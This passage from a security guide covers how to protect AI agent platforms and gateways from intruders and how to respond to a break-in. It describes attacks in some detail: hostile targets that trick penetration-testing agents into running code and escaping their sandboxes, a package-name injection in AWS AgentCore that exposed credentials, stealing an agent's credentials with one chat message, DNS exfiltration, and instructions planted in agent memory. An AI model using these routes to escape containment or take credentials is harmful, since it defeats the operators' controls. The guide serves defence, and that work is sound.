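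A limit on volume also slows an intruder down. If the firm's broker stops at 120 jobs an hour, twice the normal number, an intruder can obtain at most 240 tokens an hour and would need just over four hours to use all 1,000 credentials. Railway received its first alert later than that, six and a half hours after its break-in began, so the limit helps only if somebody responds when the broker reaches it. A patient intruder could also stay below the limit and attract no attention.

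Rules can't make every permitted action safe. An intruder can still issue many small refunds, or plant text that exploits an employee's genuine request, as in the OMNI-LEAK test. Strict rules also block some legitimate work, and staff who run into these refusals will want to loosen the rules. The accounts that can change the broker's rules should therefore be separate from those that run the orchestrator. Otherwise, one stolen login will give an intruder control of both.

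### Separate the workers from the orchestrator

Workers handle the least trustworthy material on a platform, including strangers' messages, downloaded files and code a model has just written, so the orchestrator needs protection from the workers as well as from outsiders.

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when this protection is weak. It covered 12 open-source AI agents for penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system with its owner's permission. The attacker controlled the system being tested and used it to trick the agent into running harmful code on the agent's own worker. This worked almost every time, even with leading models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and without the explicit instructions typical of prompt injection.

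From the worker, the researchers could obtain keys in 11 of the 12 tools and gain some access to the operator's own computer in ten. They report full control of that computer in eight cases, although their table of results marks nine. Three of the ten tools had no sandbox. The other seven were among nine tools that had one, and the researchers escaped it.

They mostly did this through weak divisions between the parts of the system. Some workers shared folders with the orchestrator, so a file altered in one could change the program running in the other. One orchestrator accepted commands without a login, on a network that its worker could reach. Two tools gave their workers control over Docker, as the Kestra deployment had done.

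Pasquini and colleagues propose designing the system as if the worker were already hostile. The worker holds no secrets and has its own network and files. The orchestrator sends it commands through one narrow channel and receives files through another, where a person or a program can inspect them. The worker's internet traffic passes through a proxy that allows only a list of approved destinations, which neither the worker nor the model can change. The few tools that need special rights run in separate containers, so the other tools don't get those rights.

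Penetration-testing agents are an extreme case because they run powerful tools with administrator rights inside their containers and connect to systems that may be hostile. An agent that answers refund requests should be harder to turn against its operator. But the faults the researchers found were in ordinary design choices, and n8n has a similar fault, since all its workers hold the main encryption key.

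The proposed design also stores the keys in the orchestrator. This protects them from a compromised worker, the attack the researchers studied, but not from someone who breaks into the orchestrator directly, as attackers did with RMM servers. A separate broker is a better place to keep the keys.

Separation makes the platform somewhat slower and less convenient, since workers can no longer exchange files with the orchestrator through a shared folder. It also can't be complete, because the orchestrator has to read the workers' results. If the orchestrator's model treats text in those results as instructions, a compromised worker can still influence the orchestrator.

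At the firm, an intruder who compromises one worker now has two tokens for one job. Without the separation, the intruder might have been able to command the orchestrator and obtain up to 240 tokens an hour.

### Isolation that left the credentials within reach

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS platform for running AI agents, shows why isolating a worker is not enough if the worker also holds credentials. Its Code Interpreter runs agents' code, with each session in its own small virtual machine.

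In September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust published two flaws in the software kit that developers use with AgentCore. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) explains that an agent could ask the Code Interpreter to install extra packages, and that the kit checked each package's name against a list of five forbidden characters. The list was incomplete, so a specially written name could run commands in the virtual machine. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) also attributes the flaw to an incomplete blocklist.

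AWS replaced the list in April with a rule describing what a valid name looks like. Sergio Garcia, the BeyondTrust researcher, found a way around the rule too, and AWS fixed this second flaw in July with version 1.18.1. In *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), AWS tells customers who can't upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated names to the function.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* that the virtual machine's isolation held throughout. But if a customer attached a role, or set of AWS permissions, to the Code Interpreter, AWS made temporary credentials for that role available inside the machine, where the attacker's commands could read them. Depending on the role's permissions, those credentials could give access to one folder of files or to many of the customer's other services. The attacker's activity could look like the application's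 normal work in AWS's logs.

An attack required a vulnerable version, a role attached to the interpreter and some way to influence the package name. An attacker could influence the name through a file in an untrusted code repository or a document the agent was reading. These conditions exclude many customers, but an agent that installs software for its users could easily meet all three.

The credentials were already temporary, so a short lifetime would not have solved the problem. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role if the code doesn't need AWS access, and limiting the role to narrow permissions if it does. A broker outside the virtual machine would go further, because commands run inside the machine could then request particular actions without obtaining a credential that could be used elsewhere.

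BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes another route, which bypasses the agent and its model. Someone with one particular AWS permission could read the credentials of any AgentCore role. An operator who reviews only what their agents can do would miss this, because the permission may belong to an employee or another program.

A role with broad permissions can also undo the separation between agents. In October, researchers at Zenity Labs showed that anyone who could chat with one public AgentCore agent could obtain its credentials with one message. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the default role then gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same AWS account and region, including their source code, private conversations and stored keys. Zenity says AWS narrowed the role sometime between June and the end of September. AWS does not regard the problem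 as a vulnerability.

If the firm ran its 50 agents in one account with a role like that, an intruder in one agent could reach all of them, even if each had its own virtual machine. Its blast-radius graph should therefore include each worker's permissions as well as the network connections between workers.

Outbound connections need testing too. AWS had advertised the Code Interpreter's "Sandbox" mode as completely isolated, but BeyondTrust (2026) found that it still allowed DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses. An attacker could hide stolen data or commands in those queries. AWS has since closed this route. Microsoft recommends that operators of AI gateways block all outgoing traffic except to the services they need, and filter and log DNS queries. The LiteLLM intruders tried three programs in turn to send out the keys they had found, so blocking one would not have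 been enough.

### Workers that the control plane cannot read

Many companies run their workers on Kubernetes, software that starts programs in containers and distributes them across a group of computers. Kubernetes has its own control plane, and an intruder there can normally read the secrets of the programs Kubernetes manages. The company Confidential.ai has designed a system called C8s to prevent this (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026, *C8s*).

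C8s runs programs inside confidential virtual machines. The processor encrypts each machine's memory with keys that the cloud provider's software never has. When the machine starts, the processor also computes and signs a digest, a kind of fingerprint, of the loaded software. A separate key service compares the digest with an approved value and releases decryption keys only if the two match. This process is called attestation.

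An intruder in the Kubernetes control plane can still tell a computer to run a malicious program, but a check inside the protected area rejects any program not on a signed list. The intruder can refuse to start jobs, shut machines down or interrupt the network, but can't read the programs' memory or obtain their keys. A takeover of Kubernetes could therefore stop all 50 of the firm's agents, but it would not expose any credentials.

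These guarantees depend on users trusting the chip makers, the approved software, the key service, and whoever has physical access to the computers not to tamper with the hardware. In a public cloud, the company with physical access is usually the same one whose software C8s treats as untrusted. Asad and colleagues acknowledge this and cite three recent attacks in which researchers with physical access defeated protections of this type. The guarantees also don't cover side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing.

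Flaws in the protected program are the most important exclusion for agent platforms. The hardware would have kept n8n's memory secret from the cloud provider, but code that escaped n8n's sandbox would have been inside the protected area. C8s also treats an approved worker as trustworthy whatever job it receives, so an intruder who takes over the agent platform rather than Kubernetes can send harmful jobs to approved workers, which will run them.

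C8s is therefore more useful for protecting the broker than for replacing it. The broker runs a small program that rarely changes, so it is well suited to attestation. If C8s protected the broker, a Kubernetes administrator could not read its credentials.

### Build cells by client or team

A platform can be divided into cells, each with its own orchestrator, broker, encryption keys and administrators. An MSP might give each large client its own cell and group the small ones together. A company might divide its agents by department and put those that read public messages in a separate cell.

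Cells could have limited the harm from the Kaseya attack at an MSP such as Progressive Computing, where one server gave the attackers access to 80 clients. If the MSP had used ten servers with eight clients each, the attackers would have had to break into all ten to reach every client. They could have done so because every server would have had the same flaw, but they attacked only a small share of the VSA servers on the internet, so they might have missed some of the ten.

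Dividing customers inside one console is cheaper but gives much less protection. Bishop Fox's *A GUID is Not a Credential* describes two critical flaws in Veeam Service Provider Console, which service providers use to manage clients' backups. Together, the flaws let researchers run commands, without logging in, on the server that handled every client's backups. The console's divisions between clients could not protect them from someone who controlled that server.

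Sharing an AI agent raises the same problem. In an example from AWS, a software company serves two clients with the same AgentCore agent, and one of them, a healthcare business, requires that all its requests come from its private network. Access policies on the agent can enforce this by controlling who may call it. They protect each client from strangers and from the other client's staff, but not from someone who has taken over the shared agent.

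On AWS, it makes sense to give each cell its own account, because the default role Zenity studied covered every agent in an account and region. Administrators also need separate credentials for each cell. In 2022 CISA and partner agencies advised MSPs not to reuse administrator credentials across customers. If an administrator uses the same password for all ten cells, an attacker who steals it can log in to all of them.

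The firm also has to update each of the ten cells separately, and a flaw common to all ten can still expose everything. To reduce the work, one team can prepare the updates for every cell, as long as it has no standing access to the cells' credentials.

At the firm, an intruder who controls one cell's orchestrator can reach 100 credentials and five agents. If the firm divides its job limit equally among its cells, the intruder can obtain at most 24 tokens an hour.

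### Require a second approval for changes to the whole fleet

Some systems, such as the one that distributes software updates, still have to reach every cell. An intruder who controls that system could send a malicious worker to all ten cells and undo the benefit of dividing them. The firm can require a second person to approve any change that affects more than one cell. It can then release the change to one cell and wait before sending it to the others.

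The release system must not be able to fake the approval. The second person can, for example, sign the exact contents of the change with a key stored on a physical device. Each cell then checks the signature and rejects any change without one. If only the release system enforces the rule, an intruder can switch the rule off, as the attacker with the LiteLLM owner's token could have done in October.

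The approver also has to see the code that will run. The Kaseya attackers called their job a "hot-fix", and a busy technician shown only that name might have approved it. A compromised orchestrator could also display a harmless script and send a different one. Signing the script's contents prevents this substitution, but it doesn't help if the approver signs without reading them.

A staged release would have limited the Kaseya attack even if someone had approved the job. The encryption began less than twelve hours after the first suspicious activity. If each MSP's server had sent the job to a tenth of its clients and then waited 24 hours, the encryption would have started before the rest received the job. An attacker who knew about the delay could set a later start time, but that would give defenders longer to find the job.

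Delaying urgent security fixes is dangerous. Attackers exploited the November flaw in N-central within hours of its publication, so a firm that updated one cell a day would have left the last one exposed for more than a week. The firm needs a faster route for emergencies, with the same two approvals but only a short pause between stages. Attackers will try to use that route by disguising malicious updates as emergency fixes.

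Frequent requests also lead people to approve changes without reviewing them. The approval rule works best if it covers only a few kinds of change, such as new worker software, broker rules and jobs sent to several cells.

With this measure, an intruder in the firm's release system can't change any agent without a second signature. If the intruder deceives the approver, the change reaches five agents at first instead of 50.

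| Measures added in turn | Intruder in one worker | Intruder who commands an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| None | Copies 1,000 credentials | Copies 1,000 and commands 50 agents |
| Private management interface | Same | Same, but a break-in is less likely |
| Broker | Uses up to 1,000 while connected | Uses up to 1,000 while connected; commands 50 agents |
| One-job tokens and broker rules | Uses 2, or up to 240 an hour through the orchestrator | Uses up to 240 an hour; commands 50 agents |
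| Separate workers | Uses 2 | Same |
| Ten cells | Uses 2 | Uses up to 24 an hour and 100 in all; commands 5 agents |
| Second approval and staged release | Uses 2 | Same, but can't change other cells through the release system alone |

These figures hold only if the broker itself is secure and the intruder can't use the same flaw in every cell. An intruder who takes over one cell's broker gets its 100 credentials directly, with no hourly limit.

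The broker and its rules help most against theft, and cells help most against misuse of the orchestrator. A small firm that can't afford all six measures could start with the private interface and narrower permissions, which need little new software. It could then add a broker for the few credentials that can move money or change other systems.

### Microsoft's advice and CISA's

Microsoft tells operators to treat AI gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores". Tier 0 is the highest level of protection in a company's network, normally reserved for systems that control other systems, such as domain controllers. Cohen and Fogel similarly advise companies to audit and monitor an orchestration platform as they would a credential vault. Both recommendations correct the common mistake of protecting these platforms like ordinary applications because a small team installed them as an experiment.

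Microsoft recommends that gateways require a login for every interface, run under an account with few rights, and keep their database on a private network. It also recommends giving each team a virtual key with a spending limit, which caps what a careless employee or a thief with one virtual key can spend. This limit does not restrict an intruder who has taken the real provider key, so a firm using a gateway should also set a limit with the model provider if it can.

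CISA gave MSPs some of the same advice after the Kaseya attack. It told them to put the administrators' interface behind a VPN or a firewall on a dedicated network, and to enforce two-factor login on every account.

The main difference between CISA's guidance and Microsoft's is that CISA also advises the MSP's customers on limiting what the MSP can reach. Microsoft's guidance is for the organisation that runs the gateway or platform, and contains less advice for the businesses and departments that depend on it.

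CISA's approach also suits agent platforms, because every service an agent uses can set its own limits. A payment provider can cap daily refunds, and a company's mail system can stop an agent's account from forwarding messages to outsiders. These limits still work after an intruder takes over the orchestrator and the broker, as long as neither has permission to change them.

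## What should an operator do when the platform may be compromised?

An operator who suspects a break-in should cut the platform off from everything it controls, preserve the evidence, revoke the credentials, find out what the intruder changed, rebuild, and reconnect one cell at a time. The main difficulty is that staff can no longer trust the tool they normally use to investigate and repair the fleet.

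If the platform may be compromised, the security team needs logins, logs and tools that work without it. An MSP would usually search its clients' computers by running a scan through its RMM server, but an intruder in that server may be able to interfere with the scan. On an agent platform, an intruder may be able to edit the record of past jobs or capture replacement keys as staff enter them. The security team's AI assistant is also unsafe if it reaches its model through a compromised gateway, because the intruder can forge its answers.

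### Signs of a break-in

| Sign | Related case | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway process starts a shell, a program that runs typed commands | LiteLLM gateway | Maintenance |
| The server contacts an unfamiliar internet address | RAGFlow | A link supplied by a user |
| A new or altered job touches many clients at once | Kaseya VSA | Routine updates |
| A support account is active at an odd hour or without a ticket | N-central, August | Urgent support work |
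| A new administrator has a slightly wrong email address | N-central, September | A typing mistake |
| Security software stops on a managed computer | N-central, August | A software update |

In the LiteLLM break-in, Microsoft found that the most useful early sign was the gateway starting shells and other programs it doesn't need for passing requests to models. The RAGFlow server contacted the attacker's address several days before the attacker ran code on it, which was an even earlier warning.

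No single sign proves a compromise. Microsoft gives more weight to a combination of signs, such as a gateway that starts a shell, reads its own stored keys and then connects to an unknown address. A shell is a weaker sign in a workflow engine such as Kestra, which routinely runs commands, so it helps to compare each command with a list of approved workflows.

### Whether to switch the platform off

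When a serious flaw becomes public, an operator may have to decide whether to switch off the platform without knowing if an intruder is inside. Huntress advised N-central customers to make that decision "based on risk, not panic". An attacker can use a compromised RMM server against every client, but an MSP that switches the server off loses its central view of clients' computers and its ability to update them and access them remotely, possibly when it most needs these tools.

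Huntress considered disconnecting the server safer for higher-risk organisations and for those that couldn't meaningfully reduce their exposure, for example because their server was still widely reachable from the internet. The server would stay disconnected until the customer had installed the fix and could put it behind strict network controls. Huntress did not tell every customer to disconnect.

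A company that stops its agents loses the work they do. Refund requests and customers' messages pile up, and if agents also sort security alerts, the company is less able to notice an attack. Some of the staff who used to do this work may have left or forgotten how.

An operator can roughly compare the cost of switching the agents off with the expected loss from leaving them on. Suppose stopping the agents costs a firm £20,000 a day and a fix is two days away. If an attack in those two days would cost £500,000, switching off is cheaper once the chance of an attack exceeds 8% (£40,000 ÷ £500,000). This assumes that switching off prevents the whole loss, but it prevents less if an intruder has already copied the credentials.

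An operator can also restrict the platform without shutting it down completely. In November, Bailey advised N-central customers who couldn't shut down their servers to block all incoming internet traffic and allow access only through a management VPN. An agent platform could keep running the agents that only read public information and stop those that can make payments.

The case for disconnecting is much stronger once there is good evidence of an intruder. In December 2020, after the SolarWinds compromise, CISA's emergency directive *ED 21-01* ordered US federal agencies to disconnect affected Orion servers. CISA said this was the only effective measure known at the time.

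The operator may have to decide quickly, because attackers exploited one of November's N-central flaws within hours of its publication. A firm should decide in advance who can order a shutdown and on what evidence, and that person should be reachable at weekends.

### Cut the platform's ability to command

Staff should block the orchestrator's connections at the firewall or through the cloud provider's network controls. The platform's own "pause" button is less reliable because an intruder may be able to reverse it or make it appear to have worked. If the firm uses a broker, staff should also disconnect the orchestrator from it. If several cells run the same vulnerable software, staff should disconnect all of them, even if only one shows signs of a break-in.

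The operator has to stop the workers too, since some may already have their instructions. Disconnecting a Kaseya server at noon, half an hour before the encryption began, would probably not have saved a computer that had already received the job.

### Preserve memory and logs

A server's memory can contain evidence that is not on its disk. eSecurity Planet reports that attackers on Wiz's decoy servers deleted the folder they had used to install a cryptocurrency miner while the miner kept running. Switching off such a server could destroy the best remaining evidence.

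CISA therefore told agencies to leave a disconnected server powered on if they could copy its memory or were looking for a company to do it, and to turn it off otherwise. On an agent platform, staff should also stop any automatic process that deletes or replaces workers. They should copy the logs immediately, since the server may soon overwrite them, as happened with N-central in September.

CISA originally told agencies with the necessary skills to copy a server's memory before disconnecting it. For agent platforms, disconnecting first is a better general rule, though this is a judgement. Spies like the SolarWinds attackers may wait, but a ransomware group can strike within hours, as in the Kaseya attack. A disconnected server keeps most of its memory as long as it stays powered on.

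Good evidence can also speed up recovery. In January 2021, CISA let agencies rebuild Orion if a forensic investigation had shown that the attack went no further than the malicious update's first contact with the attackers. Agencies that found signs of further activity had to consult CISA before rebuilding, and those that could neither investigate nor search for known signs of compromise had to assume they had been breached.

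### Revoke credentials where they were issued

Each credential has to be cancelled at the service that issued it, because a stolen copy keeps working after the platform deletes its own.

If the hypothetical firm had to revoke all 1,000 of its credentials by hand, and each took five minutes to find, cancel and check, the work would take one person about 83 hours, or ten people more than eight. After LiteLLM's second malicious release of 2026, on 21 October, the attacker was testing stolen cloud logins within about four and a half hours.

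A script that takes two seconds per credential could cancel 1,000 credentials in about 33 minutes. Some services may not allow scripted cancellation, and canceling 50 credentials by hand would take one person more than four hours. Staff should begin with credentials that can move money, create other credentials or control many systems. The script has to run outside the platform, where an intruder can't stop it or change its list of credentials. The firm also needs to rehearse using the script so that it discovers any changes to a service's login process before an emergency.

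The firm should cancel all the old credentials before it issues any new ones, because attackers can keep using any it misses. This happened to Trivy, the security scanner linked to LiteLLM's March compromise. Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* reports that attackers stole a privileged token in late February 2026. Trivy's team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and the attackers used their remaining access to publish malicious software on 19 March.

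Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* adds that replacing the credentials took a few days, and that the attackers may have used a token that still worked to steal the new ones. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* draws the same lesson, which is to revoke all credentials at once and only then issue replacements.

The firm's agents have already stopped by this point, so revoking every key won't interrupt them. Other software that shares those keys will stop working, so staff need to know where else each key is used.

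### Look for new accounts and altered workflows

Staff should search the preserved copy of the platform for new administrators, unexplained password resets, unfamiliar workflows and changes to the addresses it sends requests to. They also need to search the systems the platform could reach. In the one N-central break-in that Sophos found among its customers in August, the intruder created a Windows domain account called "veeam", the name of a well-known backup product, and reset the passwords of several domain administrators. The intruder also installed six remote access tools and disguised a Cloudflare tunnel as Microsoft software, including an Edge browser updater.

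An MSP that checked only its N-central server would have missed all of these. eSecurity Planet likewise advises operators of a compromised AI gateway to review every credential, tool connection and service the gateway could reach.

The operator of an agent platform should also search each agent's prompt, its stored memory and the documents it regularly reads. An intruder could leave instructions in any of these, and they would still be there after every password had been changed. No break-in reported so far is a clear example of this, so the advice rests on judgement and on tests such as OMNI-LEAK.

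### Rebuild from a known state

Restarting or updating a compromised server may leave in place the intruder's changes, such as the altered code in RAGFlow. The LiteLLM intruders also marked some of their files as unchangeable so that ordinary deletion would fail. Installing a clean copy on a new server is safer than trying to find every change on the old one. The operator also needs to fix the flaw that let the intruder in, or block the route they used, so that the clean copy is protected.

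Choosing a backup is the hard part. It should date from before the break-in, which may have happened months before anyone noticed. The intruder in Sophos's case also reached a backup server, so a recent backup may be unsafe even if its date looks right. CISA told agencies to label and isolate backups of the affected Orion versions so that nobody would accidentally restore the malicious code.

A firm can restore workflows, prompts and permissions more easily if it keeps approved copies outside the platform. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend being able to return agents to an earlier version known to work, mainly in case agents behave unpredictably. The same copies are useful after a break-in.

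### Reconnect one cell at a time

The firm should clear old jobs from the queue before it reconnects anything, as Kaseya's customers had to do in 2021. It can then issue new credentials to one cell, starting with agents that can do little harm, and watch that cell for a day or two. If the intruder still has a way in after the rebuild, they can reach only that cell.

The advice to clear the queue is based on what happened at Kaseya, but reconnecting one cell at a time is a judgement, and the reported incidents don't show how well it works. The six agencies recommend something similar for new agents, which is to increase their access and independence in stages. Reconnecting by cell makes the outage longer. If each of ten cells needs a day of observation, the last one returns more than a week after the first, so a firm may reasonably restore several low-risk cells together.

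### Preparations for recovery

Most of these steps depend on work done before the break-in. The platform should send its logs to a separate system as it creates them, and neither the agents nor the orchestrator should be able to change or delete them there. CISA required agencies that kept using Orion to store such logs for at least 180 days. That minimum would barely have reached back from the Drift thefts in August 2025 to March, when the attackers first entered Salesloft's GitHub account.

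The firm also needs an inventory that lists each credential, the service that issued it, how to cancel it and what will stop working without it. Missing even a few credentials can let an intruder in. Cloudflare's *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* describes how the company failed to replace one access token and three service account credentials after a breach at Okta, which provides login services. An intruder used them to reach an internal server and read some documentation, though Cloudflare considered the effect on its operations extremely limited.

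The six agencies recommend that operators keep a registry of approved agents and their keys, and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. A copy of the registry has to be available when the platform is off.

Emergency accounts let staff log in to the issuing services, the cloud provider and the firewall without going through the platform or the company's usual login system. These accounts are powerful, so the firm should protect them with physical security keys and raise an alarm whenever someone uses an account. The revocation script needs similar protection, because anyone who stole it could stop the whole business.

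A manual mode is a plan for doing essential work without the agents. If the firm's agents handle 60 jobs an hour and a person needs ten minutes for each, the firm would need ten people to keep up. A firm without ten spare people has to decide in advance which jobs can wait. It should also try the plan for an afternoon to check that staff can still open the order system and issue a refund.

A second management tool can also help. Bailey notes that during N-able's November shutdown, customers could still update computers and run scripts through a separate N-able service. But a backup tool that can command the same computers gives attackers another target, and if it comes from the same vendor, it may fail at the same time as the main one.

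Both eSecurity Planet and the six agencies recommend testing the response before an incident, though neither offers evidence of how much it helps. A firm can start by disconnecting one cell, revoking its 100 credentials and timing how long staff take to restore it.
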